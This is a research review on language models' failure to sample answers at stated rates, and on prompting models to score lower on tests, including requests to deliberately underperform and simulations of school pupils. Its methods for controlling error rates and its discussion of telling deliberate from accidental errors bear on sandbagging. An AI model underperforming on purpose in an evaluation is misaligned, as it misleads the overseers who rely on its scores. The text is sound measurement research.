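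Overconfidence can in principle be corrected. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes a further round of training after preference tuning, in which one objective penalises overconfidence and another protects task performance. This would bring the model's confidence back in line with its accuracy. It would not make a model that is right 95 per cent of the time give wrong answers 30 per cent of the time, because a strong, well-calibrated model is still confident in most of its answers on a school test.

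The errors that survive post-training tend to be stable. Huang and colleagues took factual questions that tuned models had answered confidently but wrongly, and sampled ten new answers to each at a temperature of 0.7. In 68 per cent of cases, the same false answer recurred. Some of this stability follows from selecting high-confidence errors. Even so, a collapsed model that fails a question will often fail it in the same way on every run. An evaluator who only repeats the test would see the same pattern that deliberate errors produce, even though the model did not err on purpose.

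## Drawing an answer at a stated rate

In the simplest request for a given rate, a user asks a model to answer A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, sends the prompt many times in separate calls, and counts the answers. Neither answer is right or wrong, so the model has no reason to refuse, and it needs no knowledge beyond the two numbers in the prompt. If it still doesn't match the requested rates, it probably has trouble making the random draw. It is then also unlikely to make random errors on 30 per cent of a test's questions, because each question would need the same kind of draw.

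### The same answer in every call

Jang and colleagues sent this request to GPT-4o 200 times at a temperature of 1 and got A every time. When they swapped the shares, asking for A only 30 per cent of the time, they got B every time. The stated shares affected only which letter the model gave. Another request asked for 1 and 5 in equal shares and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o answered 1 in all 200 calls, so it avoided the excluded numbers but didn't produce the even split.

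In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to answer 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, making 100 separate calls for each value of p. If a model followed the instruction, its share of 1s would rise in a straight line with p. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google, instead produced something close to a step. It answered 1 in only 2 of 100 calls at p = 45 per cent, and almost every time just above 50 per cent. Seven other models showed the same step. These models behave like the imitator described earlier, which always produces the likelier outcome.

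The step even overrides a model's preference for certain words. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98 per cent of the time when each had a share of exactly 50 per cent, but never when the share for "sun" fell to 49 per cent.

Yang and Zhang tested five models on a genetics problem in which a fragment of RNA could belong to either of two genes. The prompt implied that gene A should get 40 per cent of such fragments. All five models reached that figure in their reasoning but then almost never answered A.

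Newer models differ a good deal. When Jang and colleagues repeated the 70/30 request with five of them, the most common answer came up in 100 per cent of calls for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 99 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, 83 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B and 77 per cent for GPT-5.4. In 200 calls, chance would typically move the result about 3 points from a true rate of 70 per cent, so GPT-5.4 came fairly close. It did much worse on a three-way split of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, where one answer came up in 94.5 per cent of calls.

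Reasoning before answering has not removed the problem. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told recent Gemini models to act as a security guard who inspects one of four servers on each call, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who hits the least-inspected server would succeed 75 per cent of the time against a guard who chooses evenly, but 96.6 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions. With one draw per request, 10 of the 11 failed the statistical tests on every distribution.

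### Why a higher temperature does not restore the rate

For a logit gap g, the temperature that would produce a given split between two answers is

T = g / ln(desired odds)

For a 70/30 split, the gap divided by the temperature must equal ln(7/3), or 0.847, so a gap of 14 needs a temperature of about 16.5. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 in GPT-4o on this request, which needs a temperature of 17.4. OpenAI allows temperatures up to 2, where the odds would still be about 1,600 to 1. The gap was only 6.5 when the prompt didn't mention shares, so asking for a 70/30 split made the model's output more lopsided.

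A higher limit would not help either. Suppose there are 100,000 other tokens, each with a logit 30 below that of A. At a temperature of 1, their combined probability is about one in a hundred million. At 17.4, each is 18 per cent as likely as A, and together they are about 18,000 times as likely as A, so the reply would almost never be A or B. On the 50/30/20 split, GPT-4o's gap was only 3.75, so its top two answers would need a temperature of 7.3 rather than 17.4.

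Experimental results are consistent with the arithmetic. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to its maximum of 2 barely changed the step that Yang and Zhang had found. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10 with open models, but the draws still failed the tests, and the models increasingly failed to give a number in the requested format. A reasoning model also often settles on an answer in its reasoning, before the final token, so temperature has little effect on that token.

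### What post-training adds and removes

Jang and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of three small open models on five targets: the 70/30 split, a fair coin, an even choice among five numbers, and two uneven five-way splits. The table gives the total variation distance between the requested shares and the shares in 200 calls.

| Model | 70/30 split, base | 70/30 split, tuned | Mean of five targets, base | Mean of five targets, tuned |
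|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned versions are worse on average in all three families, though the tuned Llama is nearly perfect on 70/30. Mistral's developers say they tuned their model using supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so preference tuning can't be the only cause. This fits the Olmo 3 results, in which supervised fine-tuning removed the most variety.

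Two baselines computed from the targets help interpret the averages. A model that always gave the most likely option would score 0.54, the same as the tuned Qwen model. A model that chose evenly among the options, whatever rate was requested, would score 0.18, slightly better than any of the base models. The base models failed both uneven five-way splits, where choosing evenly worsens the score most. Their average is therefore good evidence that they vary their answers, but weak evidence that they follow the stated rate.

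Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, give a reason to doubt even the base models' good scores on 70/30. They told models that a coin lands heads a certain percentage of the time and measured the probability of "heads" as the next token. The base models gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 per cent whatever the stated bias. Such a model would score well on a request for 70 per cent heads and badly on a request for 30. The tuned versions followed the stated bias somewhat better, especially at 0 and 100 per cent. Jang and colleagues ran their swap test only on GPT-4o. Running it on the base models would show whether their low distances come from following the instruction or from a default that happens to match it.

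The prompts also differed. The base models saw three example questions with answers before the request, because they don't reliably follow instructions alone, and the tuned models saw none. Examples can help. Gupta and colleagues found that three example coin flips brought both versions of Llama 3.1 8B noticeably closer to the correct bias, although even 100 did not close the gap fully.

Jang and colleagues removed this difference in another experiment. They subtracted a base model's weights from its tuned successor's, multiplied the result by a factor α, and added it back to the base model. Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the tuned model, and α = 1.25 gives a model whose weights are 25% further from the base than the tuned model's. Every model saw the same prompt with the same examples. The table shows the mean distance over the five targets.

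| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base to supervised fine-tuning | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, base to finished assistant | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The distance rises with the size of the update, so most of the effect comes from the change in the weights. The tuned Qwen model scored 0.459 here and 0.540 with its usual chat format, so the prompt accounts for roughly a quarter of the original difference between the base and tuned models. More training does not in itself increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 that its developers trained further on a large body of text, mostly code, scored 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

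OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, allows a direct test of each training stage, which measures of confidence could only approximate. The mean distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each added about 0.09, and reinforcement learning added 0.03. DPO accounted for a larger share of the increase than it did in the Think version of Olmo 3, but the comparison is loose because the models and the measures differ. Each OLMo 2 stage also starts from the one before, so DPO applied straight to the base model might have a different effect.

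West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They compared the base model with Meta's tuned version and with three stages of Tulu, an openly documented recipe for post-training. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models heavily favoured 7, while the base models favoured it only slightly. Among the tuned models, the version with only supervised fine-tuning was the least distorted. The larger models were more distorted than the smaller ones throughout.

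The models also played games in which being predictable lowers a player's score. In hide-and-seek, the model picked a hiding place, and an opponent that had access to the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A player who chose each place with equal probability would win about 71 more rounds than it lost in every hundred. On this measure, the larger base model scored 51, the version after supervised fine-tuning scored 6, and the full Tulu version scored −34. In rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chose each move with equal probability would break even, the same three models scored −15, −21 and −34, and Meta's version scored −50.

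An even choice is the ideal in all of these tasks, so a model can do well by varying its output without following a requested rate. Taken with the coin-flip results, this suggests that post-training makes the model respond to the shares stated in the 70/30 request but removes much of the variation it would need to produce them. Together, these effects would produce the step that Yang and Zhang found.

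### An older result that conflicts with this

An informal experiment in 2024 found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could roughly match a stated answer rate, which GPT-4o could not. The prompt stated that the model would receive the same query 100 times independently, and that p per cent of the answers should be (A) and the rest (B). It ended with the start of the reply, "For this query, I choose (", so the model had only to fill in the letter. At a temperature of 1, both models roughly matched the requested share across the range, GPT-4 more closely than GPT-3.5. The next-token probabilities also roughly followed the requested share, but with a faint S-shape, as one would expect partway between a straight line and a step. Both models did worse when the same prompt specified a share of correct answers to simple sums.

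The experiments differ in their models, their wording and the pre-written start. The wording probably doesn't explain the different results. The 2024 prompt made clear that the model would face many independent queries, but Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o much the same in one variant, where they reported its answers over 200 runs and how far these were from the target. GPT-4o still gave the same answer every time to the 70/30 request. Only one of their seven corrective prompts helped with that request. In that prompt, they told the model that it tended to repeat one answer and that it should counteract this. The distance from the target fell from 0.30 to about 0.13, but the results for both uneven five-way splits got worse.

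The pre-written start could matter more because it makes the prompt look like a document to continue, which is closer to a base model's usual input. When Jang and colleagues gave tuned models a prompt in the base model's format, the mean distance fell from 0.540 to 0.459 for Qwen2.5, but only from 0.321 to 0.317 for OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning. These changes are too small to make a collapsed model faithful.

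The remaining explanation, and the most plausible one, is that the models themselves differ. Tuned models clearly vary, since Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 came close to the 70/30 split while most others did not. OpenAI's training recipe for GPT-4o could well have removed spread that GPT-4 still had. The conflict is still unresolved, and settling it would require running the 2024 prompt on GPT-4o with and without the pre-written start.

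The 2024 experiment also bears on the earlier guess that loss of variety might help a model stick to one rule for choosing its errors. In one variant, the prompt gave each query a number, so that a rule such as "A for queries 1 to 80" would have met an 80 per cent target exactly. This didn't work, because neither model used the same rule in every call, even at temperature 0.

### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

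Jang and colleagues tried ten ways of getting GPT-4o to reproduce the five targets. Eight asked for one draw per call, and their mean distances from the targets ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. One of these included 20 shuffled example draws in the right proportions and scored 0.50. The other two methods asked for the whole distribution in one call, either as probabilities, from which an ordinary program then drew, or as a list of 20 draws. Their mean distances were within 0.03. The model therefore has information about the rate even when its separate answers don't reflect it.

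Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) found the same gap with a different test in *Flipping Against All Odds*. Llama 3.1 70B was good at judging whether 100 coin flips generated by a program could have come from a coin with a stated bias. But when it was asked to generate flips with a stated bias itself, it often rejected its own samples.

Even when its list had the right totals, the model was laying out a pattern rather than sampling at random. Each time Jang and colleagues asked for a list, the 20 entries came in almost the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96 between calls, and for a fair coin the entries largely alternated between heads and tails. When the researchers asked for a list of one, the collapse returned in full. This patterning explains why, in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), samples that some larger models generated fitted the target better than those of a true random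 sampler. Random draws scatter around their expected shares, so a list built to match those shares fits them more closely.

Yang and Zhang found the same lack of scatter when they asked for ten answers in one call, each with a 15 per cent chance of being a 1. Independent draws would contain three or more 1s in 18 per cent of calls and exactly one in about 35 per cent. Most models gave exactly one far more often than that, and Qwen 3 gave none in nearly 99 per cent of calls. With two answers per call, the first still followed the step, while the second moved in the opposite direction, offsetting the first.

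This supports part of the earlier prediction that models would come closer to a target error rate when all the questions share one prompt. With ten answers in a call, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average came close to the requested share. But the errors would not be independent draws, because the total would hardly vary between runs and each answer would depend on the ones before it. Lists also do worse on harder targets. Gu and colleagues got reasonable shares from lists for even splits but poor ones for bell curves, and in the audit by Zhao and colleagues the median model passed only 7 per cent of the distributions when it generated its draws in batches.

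Asking a model to describe a distribution works on realistic material as well as on toy targets. Jang and colleagues took 100 opinion questions with five-point answers from Pew Research Center surveys and compared two ways of getting GPT-4o to predict Americans' replies. Asking it to answer once as each of 100 imagined respondents and pooling the answers gave a mean distance of 0.46 from the real results. Asking it once for the distribution of replies, without imagined respondents, gave 0.22. Choosing the imagined respondents to match the people who had answered each question did not help. Even on the 25 questions where the description was least accurate, its mean distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the pooled answers.

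### Varying the prompt

Some uses need a separate answer from each imagined respondent, which a description can't supply. For these uses, Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the respondent's description on every call. On the Pew questions, the mean distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls. On a subset of 13 questions, changing only the order gave 60 per cent of the improvement, and changing only the phrasing gave 56 per cent. Changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words made little difference.

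Two findings suggest that the improvement came from more than random variety, which would help almost any collapsed model. The difference between imagined Democrats and Republicans moved closer to the real difference, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. In two open models, the pooled answers also moved towards the distribution that the same model stated when asked for one.

This technique spreads the answers out but doesn't set them to a requested rate. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 using 50 paraphrases of a prompt with the options in random order. The model did well when the target was an even split, and worse when one option was supposed to come up more often than the others. Gu and colleagues show why an even split is easier. When a model asked to choose evenly among five directions tends to pick certain positions in the list, shuffling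 the list cancels that bias. A user who wants errors on 30 per cent of questions has an uneven target, which is harder to match.

### Supplying the randomness

Rejection sampling is a standard way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another, and Xiao and colleagues adapt it for a language model by describing the procedure in words. An ordinary program flips a fair coin and gives the model the result and the target distribution. The model keeps or discards the result, and this repeats until enough results have been kept. To get 70 per cent A from a fair coin, the model should keep every A and keep each B with probability 3/7. On average, 100 flips then leave 50 A's and about 21 B's, which is 70 per cent A.

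The model still has to make a random choice about each B, but errors in that choice now have a smaller effect on the final share. If it kept 63 per cent of B's instead of 43 per cent, a 20-point error, the final share of B would be 39 per cent, only 9 points too high. With Llama 3.1 70B, the absolute error summed over 101 targets from 0 to 100 per cent fell from 19.8 to 6.1. A perfect sampler would score about 3 because of chance, and a model that always gave the more likely answer would score 25. The wording of the plain request also had a large effect. Llama's error was about 25 when the prompt stated the probability of only one outcome, and between 12 and 17 when it stated both. The best wording varied between models, and longer reasoning did not consistently help.

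Rejection sampling would not help a fully collapsed model on the 70/30 request. Since 3/7 is below one half, the model would discard every B and return only A's. Its total error across all 101 targets would still fall from 25 to about 14, because the coin supplies some of the randomness, but Llama's improvement depended on its outputs still having some spread.

Putting a random number in the prompt avoids this. Gu and colleagues gave models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to use it to make a random choice. For a 70/30 split, a model can answer A if the number is below 0.7 and B otherwise. In the Qwen3 family, models with 4 billion parameters or more passed the test for an even choice of digit, and those with 8 billion or more also passed for a bell curve. The method also worked for an uneven split among four directions. The models could use a random number correctly when they were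 given one, so the difficulty is in producing it.

Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o generate a number between 0 and 1 itself and then apply the same rule. On the 70/30 target, it applied the rule correctly in all 200 calls, but every number it generated was between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. GPT-4o's choice of numbers is strongly skewed in general. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 per cent.

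Misaki and Akiba got far better results by asking for a long random string, from which the model then computes its answer. It often does this by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after division. For a 70/30 split, it could divide by 10 and answer A if the remainder is between 0 and 6. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence from a 30/70 target, calculated with natural logarithms and multiplied by 1,000. On this scale, a model that always gives the more likely answer scores 117.

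| Model | Plain request | With a self-made string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111 | 4 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 86 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 2 |
| Random number generator | 2 | – |

GPT-4o scored 117 on the plain request, which means it gave the more likely answer every time, as Jang and colleagues also found. With the string, its score corresponds to an error of about 12 percentage points, while DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B did about as well as a real random number generator. The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 play rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns, and it roughly broke even.

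Gu and colleagues report that models asked to invent their own seed favour certain seeds, which seems to contradict this. The difference may come from the number of random choices involved. A single number depends on only a few tokens, so a model that is collapsed on those tokens will repeat itself, whereas a string depends on dozens. Misaki and Akiba prove that if the characters are independent, each one multiplies the upper limit on the bias in the remainder by 2d, where d is the total variation distance between that character's remainder and an even distribution. If d is 0.25 for every character, each further character halves the limit, and ten reduce it about a thousandfold. They prove a similar result for strings whose characters depend on one another, if the model uses a suitable hash function instead of a sum.

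A model can be almost deterministic in choosing between A and B and still be quite random elsewhere in its output. To use the method, a model needs room to write and the ability to do the arithmetic. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters often got the calculation wrong, and QwQ-32B sometimes failed because it used only the first character of its string. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* uses the method as a baseline for judging models trained to sample.

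A code tool can make all this unnecessary, but its draws are not always random. Yang and Zhang mention that the web versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right shares when asked to use code. In tests by Gu and colleagues, Gemini models wrote a correct line of Python to draw a number, but the results were far from random, probably because the environment that ran the code started from the same fixed seed on each call. When told to seed the generator, for example from the current time, Gemini 3 Pro did so reliably and its draws were correct, while the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left the line out. Even with the instruction, some numbers came up too often when many calls ran at almost the same moment, presumably because their clocks gave them similar seeds.

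## Aiming for a lower score on questions with right answers

A model asked to answer 70 per cent of sums correctly starts with a strong preference for one answer to each sum, whereas a model asked for 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B has little reason to favour either letter. Suppose the model normally gets 99.9 per cent of sums right. The log-odds of the right answer are then ln(999), or 6.9. At the requested rate they would be 0.85, so the instruction has to lower them by 6.1. If it lowered them by one unit too little or too much, the model would be right 86 or 46 per cent of the time.

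The required shift also differs between questions. A question that the model gets right 80 per cent of the time needs a shift of only 0.5 to reach 70 per cent. Suppose half the questions on a test are very easy, at 99.9 per cent, and half are harder, at 80 per cent, and the instruction lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on all of them. A shift of 1.77 gives an overall score of 70 per cent, but the model gets 99 per cent of the very easy questions right and only 41 per cent of the harder ones. A model that chooses which questions to get wrong avoids this problem, because it can follow a rule and doesn't need fine control over probabilities.

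### Simple sums in 2024

The informal 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 roughly matched a stated share of A's also tested them on 100 sums as easy as 5 + 4, which both models normally got right every time. The experimenters kept the form of the A/B prompt, including a pre-written start to the reply, but asked for p per cent of the answers to be correct and the rest wrong. For each value of p, they averaged the model's next-token probabilities over the 100 sums.

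GPT-3.5 was much worse at matching a requested score than it was at the A/B task. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but it was also less accurate here than on the A/B task. Results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored above the requested level with the main prompt and consistently below it with another. In some replies the model refused, writing that deliberately giving wrong answers went against its intended use. The experimenters had not tried hard to find a good prompt and expected that one existed.

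These averages don't show whether the errors would be random or chosen. Both models are also several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### Asking newer models for a percentage

Gan and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with about 250 four-option reasoning questions. The table shows the percentage of right answers for each of their requests and models, including the two Claude results given earlier.

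| Requested share of normal ability | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8 | 97.6 | 90.2 |
| 80% | 98.0 | 96.8 | about 90 |
| 60% | 98.0 | 91.6 | about 90 |
| 40% | 22.4 | 12.8 | 89.6 |
| 30% | 5.2 | 1.2 | – |
| 20% | 1.2 | – | – |

The two large models' scores closely resemble the step pattern that Yang and Zhang found with 1s and 0s. A model that always produced the likelier outcome would score at its ceiling for targets above one half and zero for targets below it. Claude's five scores differ from that pattern by an average of 6 points and from the targets by 24. For Gemini's four scores, the averages are 5 and 27 points.

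The resemblance may be partly due to the settings. Gan and colleagues report a temperature of 0 for the reasoning questions, at which a model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.58 on every question would score 100. A run at a temperature of 1 would show whether the models' probabilities changed with the request. The request is also ambiguous, since "40 per cent of your ability" could mean a frequency or a level of effort. The small Qwen model shows no step because it did not follow any of the requests.

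The type of request affected accuracy more than the target number in it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 normally got 96.8 per cent of these questions right. It got 97.6 per cent when the prompt told it to answer at 40 per cent accuracy, to imitate a weak model or to go with its first instinct. When the prompt told it to answer as a beginner student, it got 32 per cent, 7 points above blind guessing. The same beginner prompt lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score to 83.5 per cent. GPT-5.6 can therefore give many wrong answers, but the beginner prompt did not specify 32 per cent and provides no way to request another score, such as 60 per cent.

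Raising the temperature was no substitute. Even at temperatures up to 2, Qwen3.5-4B never scored below 75.6 per cent.

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested the low end of the score range by giving three small post-trained models ten-option questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. The models ran at temperature 0 with several instructions. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over the four subjects. Random guessing would score 10%.

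| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer normally | 45 | 42 | 40 |
| Answer as a struggling undergraduate | 44 | 44 | 39 |
| Deliberately underperform, like a much weaker model | 43 | 39 | 26 |
| Pick the least likely answer | 6 | 5 | 21 |

Qwen and Phi barely responded to the request to underperform, but both scored well below chance when told to pick the least likely answer, so they must have recognised and avoided many of the right answers. They can therefore answer normally or avoid the right answer, depending on the prompt. To hit a target in between, they would have to mix the two behaviours at a stated rate. This requires a random draw, which most post-trained models fail to make even with letters. Llama complied with the vague request to underperform but could not reliably avoid the right answer when told to.

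### Norwegian pupils and a fifth-grade persona

Most researchers who want a model to score lower describe a person for it to imitate and hope its score will match that person's, rather than naming a target score. The largest test of this approach on school questions is *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, in which Krisztian Balog and Arild Michel Bakken compared six models with real pupils. The 2,359 Norwegian pupils, in grades 4 to 6, gave 71,789 responses to 750 questions about 156 short texts. Nearly all the questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, and 44 asked pupils to tick every correct box.

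The researchers split the pupils in half by school class. One half, 1,198 pupils, was the target. Comparing it with the other half shows how much two groups of real pupils differ. For each pupil in the target group, they created a simulated pupil who answered the same questions. They prompted the model to answer as a typical 10–11-year-old would, and added that the student might not always be right. They used a temperature of 0.7 and averaged three runs.

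The last column of the table compares the distribution of individual scores with that of the target pupils, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

| Group | Mean score (%) | Divergence from pupils' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Target pupils | 68.7 | – |
| Other half of the pupils | 66.1 | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 37.8 | 0.518 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 95.6 | 0.634 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.8 | 0.646 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6 | 0.679 |
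| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 97.2 | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4 | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.5 | 0.773 |

Random guessing has a lower divergence than any of the models, although it misses the pupils' average by 31 points and the models miss it by 27 to 30. Its divergence is lower because its scores are more spread out. Each pupil answered about 30 questions, so chance alone gives guessers' scores a standard deviation of about 9 points, compared with about 3 for a model that is right 97 per cent of the time. The guessers' scores therefore overlap with those of the weaker pupils, while the models' scores cluster near 100, where there are few pupils.

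Stronger models were further from the target score. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o mini on both measures, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The differences in mean score are under 2 points but reliable, since repeated runs differed by only about 0.1 points. These differences don't show that the stronger models have lost more output diversity, because a model that knows more answers will score higher whenever it fails to withhold them.

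Balog and Bakken also tested a prompt with a target score on two of the models. It described a below-average reader who gets 65 to 70 per cent of questions right and makes realistic mistakes on the harder ones. Llama 3.3 70B's gap from the pupils' average barely changed, going from 27.9 points to 27.7. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 7.3 points of the average, and its divergence fell from 0.713 to 0.106. This is the best result for a requested score among these prompting tests, and it came from a small commercial model that received one question at a time. It is evidence against the claim that post-trained models can't lower their scores to a moderate level on request. It doesn't show how the model did it, because the prompt both stated a rate and suggested which questions to fail.

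### Limiting what the model can remember

Balog and Bakken's own remedy was to take information away from the model. They based it on research showing that limited working memory, the small amount a person can hold in mind at once, restricts how well children understand what they read. The model first reads the text and writes down a few facts from it. The program then removes the text, and the model must answer from its list alone.

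In the first version, single-pass reading, the model lists up to four facts before it sees any question. In the second, targeted scanning, it sees the question first and lists up to two facts that seem relevant. Both limits come from the psychological literature and were not fitted to the pupils' scores. The table gives the distance from the pupils' average in percentage points.

| Model | Persona only | Targeted scanning | Single-pass reading | Share of gap closed by single-pass reading |
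|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 23.8 | 3.7 | 87% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 26.9 | 23.7 | 12.4 | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1 | 22.6 | 9.6 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 27.1 | 12.9 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 23.8 | 3.1 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 | 28.1 | 9.1 | 69% |

Single-pass reading closed more than half of the gap for every model. Targeted scanning closed 6 to 17 per cent, probably because a capable model given the question can usually find the fact it needs. The number of facts seems to matter more than which ones, since the results were about as good when the model listed twelve facts and the researchers kept four at random.

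The method works because the model no longer has the information it would otherwise have to hold back. Its errors come from real ignorance of the text, which avoids the problem of collapse. The method would not help with a sum such as 5 + 4, which the model can answer without the text. A smaller limit on the number of facts generally brought the scores closer to the pupils', but someone who wanted exactly 60 per cent would have to find the right limit by trial and error for each model and test.

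A much cruder method matched the pupils' scores almost as well. A program took two models' original answers and flipped right ones to wrong at random until the average matched. The divergence fell to 0.102 for Llama and 0.093 for Gemini Flash-Lite, compared with 0.093 and 0.086 for single-pass reading. The memory limit had a clear advantage in which questions the models missed, because random flips ignore difficulty.

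*KnowledgeGain* (2026) found a smaller benefit from limiting memory when models simulated people answering questions about science news. Human readers got 35.2 per cent right, while models given personas got 90.2 per cent. Adding a memory limit lowered the models' score to 77.6 per cent, closing less than a quarter of the gap.

### Prompts that name a school grade

Simulated pupils can also be too weak. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave 11 models 249 mathematics and 240 reading questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme for grades 4, 8 and 12. The programme publishes the share of pupils who chose each option, so the researchers could place the models on the same scale as the pupils.

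The researchers used the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a right answer equal the answerer's ability minus the question's difficulty. They estimated each question's difficulty from the share of pupils who got it right. To convert a language model's ability into a percentile, they set the average pupil's ability to zero and assumed that abilities follow a bell curve, which puts the average pupil at the 50th percentile.

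Each of the 11 models took six tests, covering two subjects in three grades, for a total of 66 results per prompt. With a plain prompt, only 6 results were within ten percentile points of the average pupil. When the prompt told the model to act as an average pupil in the grade, 16 were within that range, 38 above it and 12 below. The reasoning model o3-mini stayed above the 86th percentile on every test. Qwen2.5-7B fell from the 98th percentile to the 5th on grade 4 reading, close to random guessing. No combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil across subjects and grades.

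The most detailed of the grade prompts would produce a wrong score even if a model followed it perfectly. Its instructions were to give the right answer if an average pupil would be likely to answer correctly, and the most likely wrong answer otherwise. A model that did this perfectly would get every question right that most pupils get right, just like the collapsed imitator described earlier. Suppose the questions' success rates follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 points. About 75 per cent of the questions then have success rates above one half, so the model would score about 75 per cent, while the pupils average 60. The researchers also set the temperature to 0, which removes any random errors.

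### A wrong average and a missing spread

A group of simulated pupils can have the wrong average score, or too small a gap between the strongest and weakest pupils. These problems need different fixes, and a single measure of distance may not show which one is present.

The random flips in the Norwegian study help to separate the effect of a wrong average from the effect of missing differences in ability. They corrected the average without making any simulated pupil more able than another, and the divergence fell by 85 per cent for Llama and 87 per cent for Gemini Flash-Lite, so most of the original divergence came from the wrong average. The remaining divergence was still about 15 times that between the two halves of real pupils, and missing differences in ability probably explain much of it. The study's design made such differences unlikely, because every simulated pupil received the same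 description of a typical fifth-grader and their scores could vary only through chance and the questions they got.

Other studies describe different students to the model and still find little spread in scores. An, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, gave three models 379 algebra questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, along with one of five student profiles ranging from near-expert to struggling. The models scored between 96.8 and 100 per cent whatever the profile. The researchers then broke algebra down into 864 facts and steps, and gave each simulated student a probability of having mastered each one. An ordinary program used these probabilities to decide at random whether the student got a question right, and the language model only wrote an explanation to match. Scores ranged from 44.1 per cent for the weakest profile to 85.2 per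 cent for the strongest. Because this range reflects the probabilities the researchers chose, it shows that sampling outside the model can produce a spread, but not that the spread is realistic.

*HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated students with the records of real ones. Its main measure, the Wasserstein distance, is calculated by ranking both groups by score, pairing students from weakest to strongest, and averaging the size of the differences within pairs. It can never be smaller than the difference between the two groups' averages. On Chinese primary-school mathematics questions, role-played students scored about 50 per cent and real pupils averaged 83, with a distance of 33 points. On a Brazilian science exam, role-played students scored about 82 per cent and real students averaged 39, with a distance of 43 points. Both distances are about the same as the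 differences between the averages, so they give no information about spread, even though the simulated students barely differed from one another.

On a third set, of mathematics questions from the learning platform Eedi, the two failures did not occur together. When the prompt included a profile built from each student's past answers, the simulated students ranked in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But the differences between them were too small, with scores still clustered around one value, and the distance was 12 points.

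Jiang and colleagues got better results by asking the model to predict, in the third person, what a particular student would do, instead of asking it to play the student. The model first states what the student can do on the question and whether an error is likely, then writes an answer within those limits. On Eedi, the distance fell to 4.6 points. On the Brazilian exam, the average score was within one point of the real average, but the distance was still 17 points, so nearly all of the remaining error was in the spread of the scores. The improvement fits the earlier finding that models describe a distribution better than they sample from it.

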